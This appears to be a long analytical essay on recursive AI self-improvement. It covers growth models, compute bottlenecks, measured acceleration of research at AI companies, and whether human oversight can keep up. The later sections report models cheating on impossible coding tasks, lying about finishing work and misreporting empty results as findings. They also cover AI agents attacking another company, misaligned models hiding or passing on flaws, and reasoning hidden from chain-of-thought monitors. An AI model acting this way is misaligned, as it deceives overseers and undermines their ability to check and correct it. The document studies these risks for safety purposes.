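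Both halves of the ratio are uncertain. Tadepalli's central estimate of r, 1.07, is efficiency growth of 0.92 a year divided by staff growth of 0.86 a year. (These are logarithmic rates, so efficiency multiplied by about 2.5 each year and staff by about 2.4.) But companies' computing power grew too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts compute for experiments as part of research effort and cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Giving staff and compute equal weight would lower Tadepalli's r to about 0.9, below the threshold of 1.

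The efficiency figure is even less certain. Estimates in Tadepalli's sources range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. The lowest comes from work in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old kinds of model with and without particular innovations. The innovations they studied made training nearly 7,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of the growing scale of training. If a fixed stock of chips allowed only scale-independent gains to continue, r would be about 0.1 and the feedback would die out almost immediately.

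One good reply, suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they were planning large runs. A company with a fixed amount of compute would look for methods that make better use of it, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such methods exist. The historical estimates come from a period of rapidly growing compute, so they can't show how research would go without that growth.

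### The compute bottleneck

The basic model also assumes that AI researchers can work without extra equipment. In practice, they have to run experiments to find out whether their ideas work. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for chips.

Economists describe such situations with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. A common choice has a constant elasticity of substitution, a number that measures how easily one input can replace another. Write K for research compute, L for research labour and s for the elasticity. With equal weights on the two inputs, research output is:

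(½ K^((s−1)/s) + ½ L^((s−1)/s))^(s/(s−1))

If s is 0.5, this simplifies to 2KL/(K + L). With compute fixed at 1, output is 2L/(L + 1). Output is then 1 with one unit of labour and 1.998 with a thousand, and it stays below 2 however much labour is added.

The result is very sensitive to the elasticity, as the table shows for equal weights and compute fixed at 1.

| Elasticity | Output after a thousandfold rise in labour | Highest possible output |
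|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 266 | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine this formula with the growth model. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that r still only has to exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in the formula has to exceed 1, so with equal weights r must be above 2. If it is below 1, no value of r is high enough, because research output has a ceiling. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, in which case even a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

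Whitfill and Wu then estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period, so the companies should have shifted heavily towards compute if they could easily replace one with the other. Whitfill and Wu found that the companies had done so, and got an elasticity of 2.58. This suggests that plentiful AI labour could make up for scarce compute.

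Their other, equally reasonable estimate accounts for the possibility that informative experiments need to grow with frontier models. If they do, the relevant input might be the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, rather than its raw quantity of compute. On this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers without extra experiments would contribute nothing.

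The same 27 data points thus support opposite conclusions, and the data are poor. The headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company in every year spent one-third as much on research compute as on training compute. By contrast, an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the same company and year has about 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The assumption especially damages the second estimate, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

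The disagreement is about how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier scale is informative, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one at full scale. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, though they may learn little from small tests about what works at much larger ones. AI researchers might also discover better ways to extrapolate. Whitfill and Wu's formula rules this out by treating the benefit of extrapolation as fixed. A compute bottleneck is therefore a serious possibility, but the evidence for one is no better than the evidence for a high r.

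### The reproduction number

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* expresses the balance between extra research productivity and rising difficulty as a reproduction number. The term comes from the study of epidemics, where it means the average number of people each infected person infects. The effects of a small improvement in capability grow with each development cycle if the reproduction number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1.

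The reproduction number is χa/σ, where a is the potential gain in research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of this gain that survives the development process, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. In the simple growth model, a is the same as λ and σ is the same as β, so the reproduction number is r multiplied by χ. If half the gains were lost to slow reviews, failed experiments or a shortage of chips, an r of 1.5 would give a reproduction number of 0.75, which is not enough. A company whose staff check and adopt AI's ideas efficiently can have a higher χ than one whose agents work alone but produce a lot that it can't use, so χ is not a measure of autonomy.

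The paper's model includes a delay before an improvement leads to better research. However much research a company does, the feedback can't grow faster than the logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by this delay. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month delay, the effect of an improvement would take at least ten months to double. This limit is less strict than Ord's result but has the same cause.

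The reproduction number can also fall during an explosion. Suppose capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods, and difficulty rises as 2/(1 − capability), the form used in the paper's examples. If the realised gain stayed at 4, the reproduction number would start at 2 and fall to 1 halfway to the limit. Progress might still be fast after that, but it would no longer amplify itself. A new kind of AI could then raise the limit and restart the process.

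Companies also learn from one another through papers, hiring and shared software. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each also contributes 0.5 to the other, the number for the pair is 1.2. Progress across the pair would then be self-amplifying, but a company that examined only its own work would find a number below 1.

Fast progress and self-amplifying progress are different in this model. A company can speed up by buying chips and hiring people while its reproduction number stays below 1. The number can also pass 1 while progress still looks ordinary, which would be a problem for any law that used it as a limit. The paper makes clear what someone would have to measure, but it does not estimate the number from data, so it does not settle whether the threshold is near.

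### When AI can do only part of the research

Most of the models so far begin once AI can do everything a researcher does. Tadepalli instead asks what happens while AI takes over one task after another. The usual model treats research as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and that enough copies of a mediocre AI could match a brilliant one.

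Tadepalli's model avoids this by separating two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Improving capability alone means the company spreads the same limited supply of AI labour over more tasks. Accelerating progress requires both to improve quickly, and each has its own version of r.

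For efficiency, this is the 1.07 in the table of estimates. For capability, Tadepalli gets 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. The calculation starts from the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. Tadepalli then uses human completion times on 96 software and research tasks to estimate that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

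Much depends on that 60%. The tasks come from a benchmark, and a laboratory's real work may include many more long, poorly defined projects. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, each doubling would automate only about 30% of what remains.

Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges. Progress accelerated in 49% of the runs. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges reflect the published evidence and not a considered judgment of what is likely. The rate of efficiency progress mattered more than all the other inputs combined. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerated, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

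The model leaves out compute for experiments, which would tend to lower the 49%. It also makes little allowance for AI becoming better than the best human at choosing research directions, which could raise it. And because some tasks always remain for people in the model, it can't be used to predict what would happen if none did.

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate how close AI research is now to self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without more people or compute.

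They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Judging by how scores have risen with training compute, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They also estimate that r is about 1, so the feedback sustains itself if those 4.5 points double the effective research effort. Each point, which is about the difference between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, would then have to increase effort by roughly 15%.

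The current figure seems to be lower. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported getting four times as much done with AI. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave engineers almost no benefit, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and a faster engineer doesn't speed up every part of research. At 9%, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by a little under half, so each round of improvement would have less effect than the last.

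However, this is an average over more than a year, and the benefit of each point has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the figure for those points would be 19%, well over the threshold. In a note published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

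Cunningham and colleagues also give reasons why an acceleration might be short or narrow. Some parts of training have little room for improvement. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can get at most twice as fast. If AI could perfect the steps that account for half the cost of training but could not improve the rest, the total cost would fall by at most half. In a test they describe, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while people's returns diminished much more slowly.

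AI might also become excellent at problems with checkable answers, including improving its own algorithms, while advancing slowly at messier work. Such a narrow explosion would lend less support to the argument that capability itself is dangerous, because that argument depends on broad abilities. But a system that is very good at optimisation might discover a way for models to learn much faster in general, which would make the progress broad.

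Compute can also grow, because better AI earns more money, which companies can spend on chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic feedback along with the spread of ideas between fields. In its simulation, full automation of software research and just 5% automation elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years. As with the other models, the infinity only marks where the equations stop being realistic. But the simulation shows that a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself through software alone might sustain itself with help from the wider economy, though over years rather than months.

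### A large speed-up without an explosion

Most of this debate is about whether r is above or below 1, which determines what happens after the AI workforce arrives. But the arrival itself could make progress much faster, whatever the value of r. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

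Suppose software efficiency currently doubles once a year, and full automation makes research effort ten times greater. Suppose also that r is 0.7, so progress slows, and that there is no penalty for parallel work. The first doubling after automation would take 1.2 months and the second 1.6. Each would take longer than the last, and by the ninth the pace would be back to about one doubling a year. But the first eight would take less than three years in total, instead of eight at the old pace, and would make software 256 times as efficient.

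The compute bottleneck is a much better objection to the idea that AI research by AI would feed on itself than a low r, where r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers were 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could only double the initial pace of progress. With r at 0.7, diminishing returns would cancel that advantage before efficiency had doubled once.

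In support of a large speed-up, Chan and colleagues argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers, so adding researchers should speed it up. That doesn't follow if compute is a bottleneck, because research could then depend heavily on its current researchers and still gain little from millions more. In the formula with an elasticity of 0.5, cutting labour to a tenth reduces output by 82%, but multiplying labour by ten raises output by only 82%.

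Still, nobody has shown that the elasticity is that low, and AI researchers might be both better and more numerous than the people they replace. Ord, who is more sceptical than most about growth towards infinity, thinks even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous, because each year would bring as much progress as humans make in a decade. Premise 2 requires only that capability grow faster than people can understand, test and correct it. A few years at that pace might be enough, even if progress slowed afterwards.

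## How much AI speeds up AI research today

A large speed-up could be dangerous even if it faded after a few years, so it matters how much AI already speeds up work at AI companies. Estimates run from about 1.1 times to 12 times, partly because people measure different things. The speed-up on a single task, such as writing code, is usually the largest. Uplift is how many times as much work a researcher gets done with AI as without it, and it is smaller because researchers do many other things. If coding took half of an engineer's day and AI makes it ten times faster, the same day's work now takes 55% as long, which is an uplift of about 1.8. Acceleration is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate before AI contributed much to research. It is usually smaller still, because progress also depends on compute.

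### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct public evidence of acceleration at a frontier developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

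The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

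When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which could make its own trend more reliable.

The evidence also depends heavily on models that outsiders have never seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could be consistent with a single jump in progress, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and otherwise the same pace as before. The newest unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible. They raised the estimate from Anthropic's earlier published figure of 1.7 to 1.9.

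A steeper trend doesn't show that AI caused it. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which on a simple reading means AI has raised the pace of progress from 1 to about 1.7. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One candidate is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three of four measures and linked it to these models. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers larger models and better training for agents as other possible explanations for the jump in early 2026. People could have produced all of these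 advances without help from AI.

METR's reasons for the 80% are not public. Anthropic, which had the right to redact the assessment, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to take the causal claim largely on trust. The result went against expectations, which is some reassurance. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

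### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how much faster. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Cotra separates software from training compute. Capability depends on the product of the two, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. If each used to supply half of all progress and compute keeps growing as before, software must grow three times as fast for total progress to double. If software used to supply two-thirds, it must grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

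To convert a speedup in software progress into an increase in labour, Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally and combine in a Cobb-Douglas formula, which means the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. Research output is then the square root of the product of labour and compute. Without extra compute, making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour, the square of the speedup.

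Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows only at its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to hold the new pace. She thinks that after several months of this, the uplift might now be about 10, though it could be much more or less. She describes this as every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is far more useful than a team of ten. Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models.

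The calculation magnifies any error in METR's estimate and then squares it. The table applies the same assumptions to other figures from METR's assessment. It attributes the whole acceleration to AI, uses a range of two-thirds to a half for software's share of earlier progress, and omits the final adjustment for harder ideas.

| Acceleration of overall progress | Speed-up in software progress | Labour uplift needed |
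|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative estimate) | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.9 (Anthropic, central estimate) | 2.4 to 2.8 | 5.5 to 7.8 |
| 2.8 (top of the 95% interval) | 3.7 to 4.6 | 14 to 21 |

Cotra's range of 4 to 9 also depends on the Cobb-Douglas assumption. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute were 2, so that labour replaced compute more easily, the range would be 3.3 to 6.1. If it were 0.5, the severe bottleneck discussed earlier, no amount of labour could double the pace of software progress. But if AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, it must have made software progress 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast. METR's central estimates therefore count against a bottleneck that severe, at least at Anthropic, though the estimate of 1.4 is still compatible with it.

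### Eight times as much code

Companies' own figures provide another check, because they measure what researchers do instead of how good the models are. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Code output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

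Kwa (2026) estimates that eight times as much code leads to about 2.5 times as much research. Kwa is a METR researcher, and not all of his colleagues agree with him. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, a Cobb-Douglas formula multiplies research output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This result barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. It drops to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

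The estimate's weak point is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Claude's code is about 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's uplift falls to about 2. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered with otherwise. For instance, Kwa's colleagues have used it to build a tool that diagrams all the tasks in a project. On the other hand, AI probably helps with work other than coding, which would raise the estimate.

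Cotra's reasoning can also be applied in reverse, from uplift to overall progress. Kwa cites a formula from Greenblatt that gives labour slightly more weight than compute. With this formula, an uplift of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times as fast. If software supplies half to two-thirds of progress, overall progress is then 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. That is close to METR's estimate for all developers and well below its estimate for Anthropic. But the code figures are several months older than METR's assessment, and Anthropic's models have improved since.

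Anthropic tests how much Claude can speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how much waste the starting code contains and doesn't carry over to real training runs. A frontier developer's own training code presumably has much less waste to remove. The test does show that Claude is superhuman at one part of research, improving something step by step when a computer can measure each step.

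In another project, agents investigated whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They measured success by how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. But the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, where a developer would need it.

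OpenAI published its own measure in September 2026. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's research organisation was using "3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labor" by mid-August. This measures effort, so it doesn't imply that research goes three or four times as fast. The median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on agents, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. That is better evidence of a speed-up, though a growing supply of chips could explain part of the increase. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, and they handed over very little high-level planning.

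### Asking the researchers

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded work they took on only because they had AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

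Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, for the fourfold gain to be real, keeping its AI would have to be worth no more and no less to Anthropic than having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, at everything from coding to meetings. Greenblatt thought a gain that large was very unlikely. In *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

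Self-reports can be unreliable. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes part of this effect to inexperience with AI, which is not a problem for Anthropic's staff, but the trial still shows that people can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. METR (2026) later reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and found that it gave little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

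It has become hard to run a new trial of how much AI speeds up developers. METR (2026) tried, and reported that many developers now refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI. Those who refuse are probably the ones who benefit most, so the trial would tend to underestimate the speed-up. Some participants also run several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

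### Tasks without an answer key

The evidence so far is strongest for work that a computer can check. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software, now double about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

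METR also gave the models work that calls for judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even in software, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests, according to a March 2026 finding included in METR's *Notes*.

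Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, tested models on its own everyday work, including data analysis, graphic design and research planning. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of the models' work if an employee had submitted it.

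One failure is especially relevant to AI research. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A laboratory that let agents work this way without supervision could accumulate false results, and faster experiments would make that worse.

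In November Epoch tested six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ a lot in usefulness, which is a reason for caution about any measure of acceleration based on benchmarks. Epoch had also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 already did it acceptably most of the time. Other tasks will probably also be automated once a model meets all the requirements, because until then a person still has to check everything.

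Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement directly. It went through records of researchers working with Claude between January and March 2026 and found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The model's idea was judged better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

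Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had made a mistake, which favours the model. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had already chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If those rates held in general, a model's suggestion would usually be better only if researchers made the wrong choice more than two-thirds of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone, since every model faced the same moments. It suggests that the models' judgement is improving too, though it is still well short of the point where a laboratory should let them decide.

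### Discoveries in public view

If AI is speeding up technical work in general, discoveries should be arriving faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change around January 2026 in public records of discoveries, including those not credited to AI. By August, people were finding software vulnerabilities much faster and mathematical results somewhat faster. Optimisations, such as more efficient versions of known algorithms, showed no dramatic acceleration, according to the summary quoted in Human Progress' *Public cyber vulnerability discoveries have accelerated sharply*.

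Optimisation is the closest of these to AI research, so this is some evidence against a large uplift. But AI companies rarely publish the methods that make their training cheaper, and they have better models and far more compute than most people who work openly. Public records could therefore miss most of an acceleration inside the companies, though they are better evidence that there was no similar acceleration elsewhere.

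### A faster pace and a self-sustaining loop

Anthropic's progress has very probably sped up, and AI is probably an important reason. It is harder to tell whether the process can sustain itself. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a year of progress at roughly twice the old pace would fit either the start of an intelligence explosion or a single, lasting increase in pace.

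METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Anthropic has itself described code review as a bottleneck, because its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it. An automated reviewer helps somewhat, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website before they did any harm. Anthropic also has far more new ideas and projects than it can pursue.

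Even a tenfold increase in research labour might not be enough to sustain the loop. If labour and compute matter equally, it would multiply research effort by only 3.2. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that even a fourfold gain was, on average, too small. The effect of the latest models could still be larger than that average.

Growth in compute makes the evidence harder to interpret. Kwa notes that compute is roughly tripling every year, which alone would raise research input about 1.6-fold a year even if AI did none of the work. A self-sustaining loop would keep speeding up after compute stopped growing. To observe one, researchers would have to see progress accelerate from one model to the next while staff and compute stayed the same, and both have been growing at Anthropic.

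## Whether people could keep control as development speeds up

AI progress could become too fast for the people responsible for checking it to keep up, even if it never becomes self-sustaining. This is premise 2 of the argument. Premise 3 is that past some level of capability, even the developer loses control.

Rapid growth in capability is not enough to establish Premise 2, because oversight must also improve more slowly than capability. Faster development could cause oversight to fall behind by leaving less time to test each model, passing flaws from one model to the next, and making less of the work visible to people.

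### Less time to test each model

Suppose a thorough safety review takes a month, and a company builds a new model every six months. If the review starts when a model is finished, the company has five months to act on the results before the next model is ready. If AI then cuts the interval to one month, the review ends just as the next model is ready, and the company will have built that model with help from one it hadn't finished checking.

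The company could wait for each review before letting the new model work on its successor. At the old pace, waiting would lengthen the cycle from six months to seven, so skipping the review would speed up progress by 17%. At the new pace, waiting would lengthen the cycle from one month to two, so skipping the review would double the speed. A company with close rivals would therefore be under much more pressure to skip reviews at the new pace.

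The month-long review might get shorter, because AI can run many of the tests. But some tests have to run for a long time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, note that harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that it can take many such runs to observe them reliably.

Companies also learn about a model's faults by releasing it. Ord argues that if each release is a bigger jump in capability, society loses the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately capable models. He expects recursive self-improvement to speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, including a company's own deliberations.

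*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), concludes that AI capabilities have advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. This is expert judgement rather than measurement, but it comes from people who test frontier models before release. Developers can still stop when they notice a problem. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked another company in July 2026.

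### Flaws that pass from model to successor

Suppose each generation of AI has a 2% chance of introducing a serious flaw that nobody detects. Over 30 generations, the chance of at least one such flaw is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. That risk would build up over 15 years if a new generation came every six months, but over two and a half years if one came every month.

This toy calculation assumes that the chance is the same for every generation and independent of earlier ones. Nobody knows the real figure, and the result is sensitive to it. At 0.5% per generation, the chance of avoiding every flaw is 86%, and at 5% it is 21%.

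It also matters whether a flaw persists from one generation to the next. If each later generation had a 20% chance of removing an inherited flaw, the thirtieth model would have about a 91% chance of being sound, though some of its predecessors might not have been. Ordinary bugs may well be removed this way. A misaligned model that helps train and test its successors is a harder case, because it could hide the flaw or pass it on deliberately.

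Sabotage isn't necessary, however. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, the work of making AI pursue the aims people intend. Each generation helps produce the evidence that the next is safe, and the next joins the research if that evidence is good enough. The plan depends on the first generation being trustworthy and on the steps between generations staying small.

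Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent tries to undermine it. The agents learn partly from human approval, so the errors that remain in their work tend to be the ones that human reviewers miss. The agents will also make some errors that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test to the model being tested.

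Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share blind spots. If two independent checks each miss a flaw 10% of the time, both will miss it 1% of the time. If they miss the same flaws, the second check adds nothing, and both will miss a flaw 10% of the time. A safety assessment that treated these checks as independent would understate the chance of missing a flaw tenfold, even if both checks were carried out properly.

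Human research has errors too, and further experiments usually correct them. This works well for capability research, because a developer can train a model, measure its performance and try again. Alignment researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. They have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about how the powerful model would behave if it had that chance. If they are too optimistic, they may not find out until the model is in use.

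Current models are not reliable enough for such a chain. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished the task in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but the concern is that later models will do work that is harder to check.

### People see less of the work

Code output at Anthropic has risen eightfold, so a colleague who could once read everything an engineer merged could now read only an eighth of it at the same speed. The company's automated reviewer can check some of the rest, but it is also Claude, so it may share the blind spots of the Claude that wrote the code.

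Anthropic also finds that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often. This is probably because Claude makes fewer mistakes, so the decline isn't in itself a sign of lost control. But people who rarely intervene may come to understand the work less well. One employee described days when everything breaks for no apparent reason and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

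When people can't inspect all of an AI agent's work, companies can have another AI system monitor it. The monitor looks at the agent's actions and often at its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from this evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

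Reading a model's chain of thought helps people monitor it only if the model needs to write its reasoning down and the text reflects what it is doing. Both conditions are weakening. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a decline in several properties that monitoring depends on. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are declining faster than they expected.

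One of AISI's tests required models to solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Both times are estimates of difficulty, but rounding can't explain a nearly sevenfold increase.

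Ordinary progress in AI can make models harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training data made by other models can give a model more control over what its written reasoning contains. As AI takes over more of the research, models will probably produce more of the training data, so automation could make the next generation harder to monitor as well as faster to build. OpenAI cautions that its two metrics measure monitorability imperfectly, but it expects monitoring through reasoning to get harder as models grow more intelligent.

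Models might need less monitoring if they became better behaved. Mills (2026) suggests in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that they may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. This is possible, but the chain of thought is one of the main ways developers find out whether a model is safe. As it becomes less informative, developers have weaker evidence that behaviour has improved.

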